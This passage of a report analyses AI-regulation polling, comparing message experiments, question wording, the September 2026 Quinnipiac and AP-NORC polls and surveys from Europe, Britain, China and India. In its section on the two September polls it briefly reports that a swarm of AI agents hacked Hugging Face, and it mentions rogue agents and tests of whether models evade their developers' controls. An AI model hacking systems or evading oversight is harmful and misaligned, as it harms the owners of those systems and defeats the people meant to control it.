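Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI. In the group that read nothing, 64% said yes. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The effects were similar in all three countries.

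Policy views did shift, but modestly, even though respondents had to correctly answer questions about the statement they had read before they could continue. Reading about both the good and the bad made people more likely to want intervention.

"Intervention" could include subsidies for AI, though, so support for it isn't necessarily support for safety rules. The optimistic and balanced statements both increased support for tax credits for innovation. When respondents chose specific policies, all three statements slightly raised support for a category that combined stronger regulation of AI and social media with breaking up big technology companies. For the optimistic statement, at least, this seems to be more because respondents had just thought about the subject than because they were persuaded.

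The statements mostly weakened what people already believed. The optimistic statement reduced the demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic about AI and jobs. This fits the theory that people answer by averaging whatever is on their minds, because a message has the most effect when it raises something the person wasn't already considering.

About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the respondents again and found no remaining difference between the groups. If those people were evenly divided, each group had about 750 members, and the margin of error on a difference between two groups would be about 5 points. The researchers could therefore have missed a lasting effect of 3 or 4 points, but they would probably have detected the original gap of more than 9 points between the optimistic and pessimistic groups if it had lasted.

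The study also measured whether people act on such views, which is rare. Almost 43% said they would sign a petition about AI and automation, and about 3% went on to sign one on Change.org. Part of the drop must come from the inconvenience of following a link at the end of a survey, but expressing support in a poll clearly takes much less effort than even a small political act.

### Messages about safety and competition

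Arguments about a rival country have also had mixed effects. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an experiment from Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, in which respondents read different messages about an AI arms race. They then rated two statements, one favouring more investment in military AI and the other favouring cooperation with China. Most of the messages changed little, and people who read them agreed about equally with both statements. One message reduced agreement with the investment statement by 27%, and people who read it were also more likely to treat the two statements as mutually exclusive.

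That experiment was about weapons, but it shows how a message can make people see a conflict between goals they would otherwise support at the same time. Someone who wants both AI rules and an American lead may likewise see no tension until a campaign points one out.

In their conjoint experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg varied whether a proposed rule aimed at safety or innovation. Respondents preferred rules aimed at safety. Everyone had first read about AI's benefits and risks at similar length, so this preference didn't depend on hearing only about dangers. It was stronger among people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, which fits the larger effect of the risks article in the 2024 experiment. Left-right ideology made no difference to the preference.

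### Why question wording moves results more than messages do

The effects of messages are small compared with many of the differences between polls. The table shows examples of both, in percentage points of support.

| What changed | Difference | Kind of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Battiston and colleagues: a pessimistic statement instead of none | 7 | Randomised |
| AI Policy Institute, January 2025: an argument on each side of cybersecurity standards | 4 | Same people, asked twice |
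| Demand Progress: rules set against faster progress instead of standing alone | 22 | Same people, two questions |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026: a ban set against standards instead of no regulation | 42 | Same people, two questions |
| SB 1047: a supporter's description instead of an opponent's | 49 | Different polls |

YouGov's three wordings on the 2023 pause also produced gaps of no more than 4 points.

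The last three rows exaggerate the effect of wording, because the questions were not randomly assigned and some asked about different things. But the differences in those rows are so much larger than in the others that this probably isn't the whole explanation. A message adds one consideration to everything else people believe about AI, while a new alternative changes what they are choosing between, so they can give a very different answer without having changed their minds.

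The Chamber of Commerce's poll question about SB 1047 was also a powerful message, because few respondents can have known enough about the bill to notice what the wording left out. A single article only slightly shifts people's general feelings about AI, but people have no existing feelings about the contents of a bill they have never heard of. Wording can therefore bias a poll about a specific law more easily than a poll about whether AI needs rules.

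Real campaigns also have an advantage over these experiments because an industry or safety group can repeat its argument until the vote. Respondents in the three-country study read one statement once, and the effect had shrunk or disappeared within about two months.

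## Two polls taken in the same week of September 2026

Two polls from late September 2026 asked about many of the same subjects in different ways. Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,202 American adults on September 24–27, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, and the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research surveyed 2,140 on September 24–28, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Because the polls were taken at nearly the same time, differences between their results are more likely to come from wording than from a change in public opinion, although nobody randomly assigned respondents to one wording or the other.

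Neither pollster campaigns on AI. Quinnipiac University (2026) pays for all its polls itself. AP-NORC belongs to the Associated Press news agency and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. It drew its respondents from NORC's probability-based panel.

Both polls followed a summer of alarming news about AI. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that such incidents led Dario Amodei to promise that Anthropic would slow development of its most advanced models. President Trump opposed a slowdown. The White House announced its voluntary safety accord on September 29, after both pollsters had finished interviewing, so neither poll measured opinion of it. Quinnipiac published its results the next day, so they are easy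 to misread as a response to the accord.

| Subject | Quinnipiac | AP-NORC |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 86% support independent safety standards, even if AI development slows; 81% put safety before innovation | About 8 in 10 call keeping AI under human control extremely or very important |
| Innovation | Asked only against safety | About half call promoting it extremely or very important |
| China | 69% call staying ahead important | Slightly under half call competing extremely or very important |
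| Pace | 30% would stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% would slow down | 64% say too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

### Independent standards, even if development slows

Quinnipiac University's figures for standards and pace come from *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The question about standards was a trade-off question, and only 9% opposed the requirement. Among people who took a side, 91% favoured it, almost the same as the 90% who chose rules over speed in the 2025 Gallup poll.

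Quinnipiac's result is better evidence of support for safety testing than Gallup's. Gallup asked about keeping rules for both AI safety and data security, while Quinnipiac asked about requiring companies to meet a safety standard, which would be hard to show without some kind of test. But Quinnipiac's question covered all companies that develop AI, not just frontier developers, and didn't specify who would write the standards or whether companies would have to meet them before releasing a model. It also offered no opposing position, so some people's tendency to say yes probably raised the 86% somewhat.

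The word "independent" may also have helped. Only 54% in Demand Progress's poll favored "more government oversight" even if it slowed progress. The standards in Quinnipiac's question needn't come from the government or the companies, and people are suspicious of both. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said they trusted neither political party to handle AI well.

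Mentioning slower development seems to have deterred few people. When Quinnipiac asked how important it was for the country to establish guardrails for AI, without mentioning any downside, 91% said very or somewhat important and 7% said not so important or not important at all. Support was only 5 points higher and opposition 2 points lower than for the standards. But the two questions were about different proposals, so comparing them doesn't cleanly measure the effect of mentioning slower development.

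A better reason for caution is that most respondents wanted slower development anyway, so "even if it slows down AI development" didn't describe a drawback to them. Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do about the pace of development, and 77% chose stopping or slowing down. If everyone answered both questions, at least 63% of adults (86 + 77 − 100), or nearly three-quarters of the standards' supporters, both supported the standards and wanted companies to slow down or stop.

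That leaves at most 23% of adults who wanted neither a stop nor a slowdown, including people with no opinion. At least 9% of adults (86 − 77) were in this group and still supported the standards. So at least about two in five of the people who didn't say they wanted slower development would accept it for the sake of safety standards, and the true share could be much higher.

### Slowing down and staying ahead of China

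More people would mind losing to China. According to Claims Journal, 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought it was important to stay ahead of China in AI. Again assuming that everyone answered both questions, at least 55% of adults (86 + 69 − 100) held this view and supported the standards, or about four-fifths of those who thought staying ahead was important.

Support for staying ahead of China is harder to reconcile with the answers on pace. 77% of adults thought staying ahead was important, and 69% wanted American companies to slow down or stop, so at least 46% (77 + 69 − 100) held both views. That minimum is about 60% of those who thought staying ahead was important.

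As with the Gallup answers, the two views can be consistent, but some respondents may never have considered them together. Claims Journal, which carried a Bloomberg article on the poll, says it's unclear how respondents rank competition with China against AI safety. People were split when Politico's pollster asked them earlier that month to consider both together.

The 69% also probably includes many people who don't care much about the lead. Quinnipiac's figure of 91% for guardrails combined "very important" (74%) with "somewhat important" (17%), and its figure for China may do the same. AP-NORC counted only "extremely" and "very" important, and slightly under half of adults gave competition with China one of those ratings. This fits the June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), in which 43% rated American leadership "extremely" or "very" important and 77% rated it at least "somewhat important".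 The gaps of more than 20 points between the three pollsters may therefore come largely from which answers each one counted.

If Pew's stricter figure of 43% and Quinnipiac's 86% apply to the same public, at least 29% of adults both care a lot about leading and support the standards. That is two-thirds of those who care a lot. This estimate is rough because the polls were three months apart and each has its own sampling error, but it suggests that the overlap doesn't depend on people with only a mild interest in the race.

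### What ratings show and what choices show

AP-NORC asked people to rate how important several goals should be in the government's approach to AI. Respondents didn't have to choose between goals, so someone could call human control, innovation, jobs, the environment and competition with China all extremely important, and AP-NORC would count that person in favour of each. The ratings are a good measure of how many people value each goal, but weak evidence of what those people would do if two goals conflicted.

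A question that makes people rank one goal above another doesn't show how close the decision was. Someone who thinks innovation is worthless and someone who thinks it is nearly as important as safety will both put safety first, and the pollster will count them the same way.

The September polls suggest that many people who put safety ahead of innovation still value innovation highly. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81% said safety should come before the pursuit of innovation, close to the 80% who put the public interest before innovation when Fox News asked in May. About half of AP-NORC's respondents called promoting innovation extremely or very important. If both September polls are roughly right, at least 31% of adults (81 + 50 − 100) put safety first and also think innovation is highly important.

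AP-NORC's own figures also show that most people who highly value AI innovation want AI kept under human control. About 80% of respondents rated human control highly and about 50% rated innovation highly, so at least 30% must have rated both highly. That is at least three-fifths of those who rated innovation highly.

The two methods gave the same order. Human control got more high ratings than innovation, and safety ranked above innovation when people had to rank them. This is reassuring because the methods have different weaknesses. People who rate everything highly can inflate a rating, but they would also inflate the ratings for innovation and China. A false choice between safety and innovation can distort a ranking, but AP-NORC's respondents didn't have to choose.

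However, someone could think it extremely important that humans stay in control of AI and still trust companies to ensure this without any rules. AP-NORC's 8 in 10 is therefore weaker evidence of support for safety testing than Quinnipiac's 86%, even though AP-NORC's sample was larger.

The distinction matters for elections too. In a Quinnipiac University poll of registered voters released on September 29, *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House*, 71% preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails on AI. But in another September poll, reported in Semafor by Gold (2026) in *The public wants a say in AI development*, AI came last among 13 issues that voters said they cared about. Many people would prefer a candidate who is strict on AI if the candidates were otherwise the same, but candidates usually differ in other ways.

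### Which danger people had in mind

Levels of concern are also ratings, and mild wording can make them very high. Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", including 38% who were very concerned and the rest somewhat concerned. In a poll for *The Economist* that ended on June 1, YouGov (2026) tested a starker claim, that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, and 22% agreed while 50% disagreed. These results are compatible because a person can worry about a possible disaster without expecting it, but a headline writer could use either to describe how many Americans fear extinction.

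Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing harm on their own. More people chose misuse by humans, by 52% to 33%, despite the summer's news about rogue agents. Testers can look for both dangers, for instance by checking whether a model will help someone make a weapon and whether it will evade its developers' controls. But the 86% probably reflects more concern about criminals, terrorists or governments using AI than about runaway AI.

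### Stopping, slowing down and "too fast"

Claims Journal reports that nearly eight in ten favoured "slowing or stopping AI development altogether", which combines two quite different positions. Only 30% wanted the development of powerful systems to stop until their safety could be evaluated, a condition that companies could meet. The larger group, 47%, wanted companies to slow down. CBS News also found that Americans want a slowdown, not a stop.

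Offering a slowdown as an option probably reduced the share who chose to stop. In the Politico poll two weeks earlier, 48% chose a pause over continuing, and some of them would presumably have chosen a slowdown if it had been offered.

AP-NORC asked about the current pace of AI development rather than what companies should do, and 64% said it was too fast. If both polls are accurate, at least 13% of adults (77 − 64) want companies to stop or slow down but wouldn't say AI is developing too fast. These views can be consistent, since someone may have no complaint about progress so far and still want the next, more powerful systems to wait for a safety evaluation. Quinnipiac's mention of safety may also have given people a reason for caution that AP-NORC's question didn't.

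In March, Quinnipiac University had also asked about pace. In *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 51% said AI had developed faster than they had expected, 38% said about as expected, and 8% said not as fast. These answers don't show whether people think the speed is a good thing, since an enthusiast may be delighted that AI has developed faster than expected.

### Do the answer options explain the spread?

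Several other pollsters asked in 2026 whether AI was moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives results from February. YouGov (2026) asked in early May and again about three weeks later, in the poll that included the extinction question. The last column of the table leaves out anyone who was unsure or gave no answer.

| Poll, 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure or no answer | Too fast, among those who chose |
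|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 17–23 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| YouGov, May 9–11 | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% | 71% |
| YouGov, May 29–June 1 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% |

The share who said "too fast" fell from 71% to 65% in the three weeks between the two YouGov polls, but the drop almost certainly comes from the answer options rather than a change in opinion. In the later poll, 12% of respondents chose none of the three answers, while nobody did in the earlier one, so the share who said "about right" fell as well. Among people who chose one of the three answers, the share who said "too fast" rose slightly.

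The same explanation doesn't work for Pew and AP-NORC. Their raw figures for "too fast" are nearly identical, and leaving out unsure respondents creates a 10-point gap. AP-NORC had almost no unsure respondents, but compared with Pew, the extra answers went to "about right" and "too slow". Perhaps unsure people mostly lean towards "about right" when a pollster makes them choose. In that case, leaving them out of Pew's results exaggerates concern, and the raw 63% is the better figure. The YouGov polls don't fit this pattern, however, because "too fast" was also higher when nobody was unsure.

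The answer options explain one difference well, but not the overall spread. Across the four polls, the "too fast" figures span 8 points before the adjustment and 10 points after it. Some of the remaining spread must come from sampling error, wording and the kinds of people each pollster reached.

Two polls of registered voters found somewhat less concern. *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) describes a Fox News poll from early 2026 in which six in ten said the use of AI was moving too quickly and one in three said the pace was about right. A voter might be comfortable with the use of AI, such as chatbots at work, but not with its development, such as the race to build stronger models.

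The lowest figure is from the poll that Gold reported, in which half of 1,502 registered voters said AI was moving too fast. An "unsure" option could explain the gap with AP-NORC's 65%, but only if about 23% of voters had chosen it, well above the 16% in Pew's survey. The sponsor's interests don't explain the low figure either. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician the AI industry opposed when he ran for Congress, and such a group would hardly gain from a low figure. The poll may be an outlier.

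None of these results suggests that the summer's incidents caused a large shift. AP-NORC's 64% in late September is about the same as Pew's 63% in February. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53%, little changed from March, although opposition to a new data centre in respondents' communities rose from 65% to 72%.

### The parties in September

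The answer options had a much larger effect on a question about the political parties. In Quinnipiac's September 29 release, 42% of registered voters thought the Democratic Party would do a better job of handling AI and 29% thought the Republican Party would, a Democratic lead of 13 points. Another 13% volunteered that there was no difference. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a Democratic lead of only 2 points in the AP-NORC poll, where 23% of respondents trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither could be trusted.

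Part of the gap may be due to the samples, since AP-NORC included adults who aren't registered to vote. But people who distrust both parties have to volunteer that answer if the pollster doesn't offer it, and many will instead name the party they dislike less. The leaning behind the Democrats' larger lead in the Quinnipiac poll may therefore be quite weak.

Labow found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave high ratings to human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation as goals of AI policy. But more Democrats than Republicans rated the environment highly, and more Republicans rated competition with other countries highly. The parties seem to disagree more about how much weight to give to China than about whether safety or innovation matters.

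Democrats and Republicans also differed on the pace of AI development. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. The gap was much smaller in two YouGov polls that spring, which found 77% and 68% in early May and 71% and 66% three weeks later. Compared with the later YouGov poll, AP-NORC's figure was 12 points lower among Republicans and 5 points higher among Democrats.

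Trump may be one reason. Fortune notes that by the time of the AP-NORC poll, he had argued against slowing AI development because China could gain an advantage, and some Republicans may have followed him. Comparing polls from different pollsters can't establish this. But if he did change their minds, it was more about the pace of development than about the goal of keeping AI under human control, which Republicans were still about as likely as Democrats to call highly important.

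## How people in other countries answer

Few countries are ahead of China in AI, but many governments outside the United States have also argued that strict AI rules would hold back their industries. In 2025, a year after celebrating the EU's AI Act, the European Commission called for simplifying it and dropped a planned law on liability for harm from AI. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, studied whether citizens also wanted lighter rules.

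### Six countries in April 2025

AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) reports an online survey of 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States, an average of about 1,160 per country. Each sample matched the country's population aged 18 to 70 on age, gender, education and region.

One question was "Which aspects of life should AI regulation protect? Choose your top three aspects." Human rights came first in every country. Danish and Dutch respondents put national security ahead of economic well-being, while respondents in the other four countries did the reverse. Technological innovation was a notable choice in Japan, South Africa and the United States, but it ranked below human rights and economic well-being.

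Respondents also rated their agreement with six statements about regulation. In all six countries, people disagreed that technology companies should be free to develop AI without government restrictions, and they wanted the government to decide when AI is safe. They also thought that governments should regulate only high-risk systems. A politician could fairly cite that last answer to support lighter rules for ordinary software, but it is also compatible with safety testing rules for frontier models, which most people would probably consider high-risk.

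The answers support AlgoSoc's conclusion that citizens don't want deregulation. They are weaker evidence that people would accept slower innovation, because respondents could choose three priorities and agree with statements without giving up much. Someone who picked both human rights and innovation, for example, wanted regulation to protect both. AlgoSoc also found that many people were ambivalent about how to regulate AI.

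In the University of Amsterdam's *There is a mismatch between what governments decide on AI regulation* (2025), Sophie Morosoli, one of the researchers, calls the argument that regulation hampers innovation "misleading". She thinks good rules can help innovation by providing stability and increasing consumer trust. The survey doesn't show that respondents shared this view. It was part of a study of AI and journalism, so some respondents may have been thinking about fake news.

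### Polls that name a cost

In autumn 2025, YouGov asked people in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain to choose between effective regulation and free development. A majority in every country chose regulation, even if it slowed AI down.

Eurobarometer, the European Union's own survey, asked a similar question in February and March 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU’s edge in AI clouded by gaps in tech and talent*, 2026). It found that 80% favoured careful regulation (European Commission, *Children’s protection online is high priority for 92% of Europeans*, 2026), while 15% wanted as few restrictions as possible (The Brussels Times, *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools*, 2026, which also gives the wording).

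Two polls from outside the EU came from organisations with opposite leanings. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024) describes a British poll from the Center for Data Innovation, part of an American think tank that generally favours light regulation. Minderoo Foundation's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026) covers an Australian survey conducted for the foundation's Safe AI campaign.

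| Poll | Rules or caution | Speed or freedom | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, seven EU countries, 2025 | Effective regulation, even if AI develops more slowly | Free development, even if the industry is less regulated | 55–73% to 11–20%, depending on the country |
| Eurobarometer, 2026 | Careful regulation for safety, even if developers face "some constraints" | As few restrictions as possible, even if this means "some safety risks" | 80% to 15% |
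| Center for Data Innovation, UK, 2024 | Move responsibly, at the expense of speed | Move fast, to stay at the frontier | 43% to 39% |
| Minderoo, Australia, 2026 | Strict rules | Minimal rules | 69% for strict rules |

The results of the two EU polls look much like those of American polls with the same design. The downside in Eurobarometer's question was milder than the one in YouGov's, since "some constraints" could mean little more than paperwork. This may be why Eurobarometer's majority was larger than YouGov's in any country.

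The 2024 British poll came closest to an even split. Its cautious option included a drawback, while its fast option included only a benefit. In the same poll, 56% wanted policymakers to move cautiously before making new laws. That question was about caution by lawmakers, so someone who generally likes caution could agree and still want companies to slow down.

The Australian survey is unusual because it also offered a "balanced" approach that keeps people safe and enables innovation, which was the most popular answer. 69% chose strict rules over minimal ones only when Minderoo removed that option, so some of them must have preferred a balance. But as with the similar statement in the Third Way poll, this doesn't show that they thought a government could deliver both.

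In the Eurobarometer survey, 74% of respondents also supported helping EU companies develop European-owned AI tools. Since 80% wanted careful regulation, at least 54% (80 + 74 − 100) wanted both. Around the time these results came out in June 2026, the European Parliament approved a delay to some of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

### Testing and independent regulation in Britain

The strongest British support for testing comes from a poll by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute that advocates binding rules. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that 89% of the 1,928 UK adults polled in late 2025 agreed that companies should not roll out AI products until they are proved safe, "even if this slows things down". In the same poll, 82% supported mandatory safety testing, and 89% said it was important to regulate AI independently.

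In the British poll, 89% wanted the government or regulators to be able to halt the use of tools found to cause harm. In Verasight's American poll, a power to block risky systems was less popular than independent review. The British question may have drawn more support because it let regulators hold the power, while Verasight's gave it to the federal government.

Only 38% agreed that it was important to keep up with other countries on AI even if this meant lighter rules, while 89% wanted proof of safety before release. If everyone answered both questions, at least 27% of adults (89 + 38 − 100) agreed with both, or at least seven in ten of those who accepted lighter rules. They may think lighter rules could still include a safety test, or some may have agreed with whatever they read. The tendency to agree would inflate both figures, so the real gap is hard to know but clearly large.

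An earlier survey, conducted for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found less support for an independent regulator. The research organisation NatCen reports that 58% wanted one to oversee AI. According to Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation*, more than 75% wanted the government or independent regulators, rather than companies alone, to oversee AI safety. People have more ways to disagree when asked who should oversee AI than when asked whether independence is important.

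According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), 72% of the public said laws would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey, before ChatGPT was released. NatCen describes the 72% as supporting laws on AI use, which isn't quite the same.

The question about comfort comes closer than most to testing whether rules can help AI. Parker argues that proving AI safe before it is sold would build public confidence and use faster, and people who feel more comfortable with AI may use it more. But the result is about use, not how fast companies can build new models.

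### China and India

The best comparable evidence from China and India comes from the conjoint experiment in which Lundgren and Tallberg had people choose between safety and innovation proposals. People preferred safety most strongly in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, less strongly in Brazil and South Africa, and modestly in India. In China the preference was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.072), although it was statistically significant without the survey weights.

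Chinese respondents still tended to agree that AI requires regulation. Before the experiment, all respondents rated their agreement with that statement from 1 to 7, and China had the highest average, at 5.59. This may partly reflect a habit of giving high ratings, since Chinese respondents also rated every kind of proposal more highly than people elsewhere did. India had the lowest average, 4.77, which is also above the midpoint of 4.

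Respondents to these questions weren't told that rules would slow AI down, so their answers can't show whether people in China or India would accept a delay as readily as Americans or Europeans. But a 2024 survey in China, India and four other countries, *Preferences over AI Regulation*, found that arguments about the costs of regulation, the risks of AI and the alternatives to government rules could affect support. Arguments also affected opinion in the experiment in the United States, Germany and Italy.

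The countries differed on who should make the rules, too. Chinese, German, British and American respondents preferred governments to technology firms, Brazilians slightly preferred the firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. AlgoSoc's Brazilian and South African respondents had wanted the government to decide when AI is safe. Both results can be right, because a person may want officials to judge safety but trust companies more to write the rules. People may also find it easier to agree with a statement about the government than to choose the government over an alternative.

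### Do hopeful countries want fewer rules?

If people saw rules mainly as an obstacle to AI, we would expect the countries most hopeful about AI to want the fewest rules. Stanford HAI reports that excitement about AI in 2025 was highest in China and Indonesia and generally low in North America and Europe. The table lists the seven countries in the conjoint experiment with two other results from the *AI Index*, both from Ipsos surveys. The third column shows answers to the double-barrelled choice between AI innovation and protecting industries.

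| Country | Trust their government to regulate AI responsibly | Put innovation before protecting industries | Average support for regulating AI (1–7) | Preference for safety over innovation in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31% | 53% | 5.40 | Strong |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 54% | 5.54 | Strong |
| Brazil | 48% | 62% | 5.28 | Weaker |
| Germany | 49% | 63% | 5.30 | Strong |
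| South Africa | 55% | 47% | 5.07 | Weaker |
| India | 65% | 46% | 4.77 | Modest |
| China | No figure | No figure | 5.59 | Not significant |

People in China were more hopeful about AI than people in Britain and the United States, and supported regulation at least as much. However, they cared less about putting safety ahead of innovation. The simplest reading is that people in hopeful countries want both regulation and innovation, and give innovation more weight than people elsewhere do.

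The pattern within Europe is similar. *Europeans are embracing AI, but still want tighter regulations* (Trindade Pereira and Yilmaz, 2025) reports that, of the seven countries in a YouGov poll, Spain had the highest share of people who thought AI would be good for society, at half, and the highest share in favour of regulation, at 73%. One country can't establish a rule, but Spain's results are hard to reconcile with the idea that hope about AI makes people hostile to regulating it.

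The Ipsos question was about protecting industries rather than people, and India's results show how much that matters. India had the smallest share choosing innovation in the Ipsos survey, but one of the weakest preferences for safety in the experiment. Germans, by contrast, mostly chose innovation in the Ipsos survey and safety in the experiment.

In the table, support for regulation was lower where people trusted their government more to regulate AI. Across the six countries with both figures, the correlation is about −0.9. Some other difference between the countries, such as wealth or who joins online panels, is a more likely cause than people who trust their government seeing less need for new rules. Lundgren and Tallberg found that an individual's trust in government made no difference to their support for regulation.

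The trust figures also depend on the question's wording. In the Ipsos survey, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of 30 countries. When Pew asked that spring about regulating AI effectively, 44% trusted it to do so. Pew also asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted other powers to regulate AI. A median of 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. So the EU's stricter rules haven't obviously reduced trust in it abroad, though people may trust it for reasons unrelated to AI.

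Hopeful answers about AI may not mean the same thing in every country. Kiss (2025) finds that people in more democratic countries accept and trust AI less, even after accounting for differences in AI literacy and population. Some people under authoritarian governments may hear less criticism of AI or feel less free to express it, which would make their countries look more hopeful than they are.

### Samples, translation and the word "AI"

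Online panels are less representative in poorer countries, where panel members are more likely than the general population to be educated and live in cities. Stanford HAI warns that this was true of Nigerian respondents in another survey. In Lundgren and Tallberg's Indian sample, 58% were in the highest education group and 5% in the lowest. The survey company corrected for this by counting some people up to 17 times as heavily as the average respondent.

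If survey weights average 1 and have a standard deviation of *s*, a sample of *n* people has an effective size of roughly *n*/(1 + *s*²). For India, this is 2,060/(1 + 2.39²), or about 307 people. The Chinese sample needed little correction and had an effective size of about 1,925. The Indian respondents were also the least attentive: 47% passed a test of whether they had read a question properly, compared with 61% overall. Careless answers tend to make real preferences look weaker, so India's preference for safety may be stronger than it appears.

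Unrepresentative samples can also bias results in different directions. Support for regulation rose with education, so a panel with too many graduates overstates it. But the preference for safety over innovation was about 8.5 percentage points weaker among well-paid, highly educated professionals and managers than among people with none of those advantages. AlgoSoc left out people over 70, who may support rules more, since support rose with age in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey.

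Translation adds another source of error. The German word *Sicherheit* and the Spanish *seguridad* can mean either safety or security, so a question about AI safety may make people think of hackers in one language and accidents in another. Professional translators can reduce such differences, but they can't always find a word with the same range of meanings.

Most of these surveys also asked about AI in general. The British poll on proof of safety was about "AI products and services", which covers shopping assistants as well as frontier models. The demand for transparency is also general, and a label on a chatbot would be enough to satisfy it. Across 30 countries in 2025, 79% told Ipsos that products using AI should have to disclose it. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) reports an average of 80% on transparency across 32 countries a year later, with Britain higher.

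Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the "handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The government had not proposed a bill by December 2025. British polls show that the public wants AI products tested, but a minister could meet much of that demand through rules for hospitals, banks and shops without regulating frontier developers.
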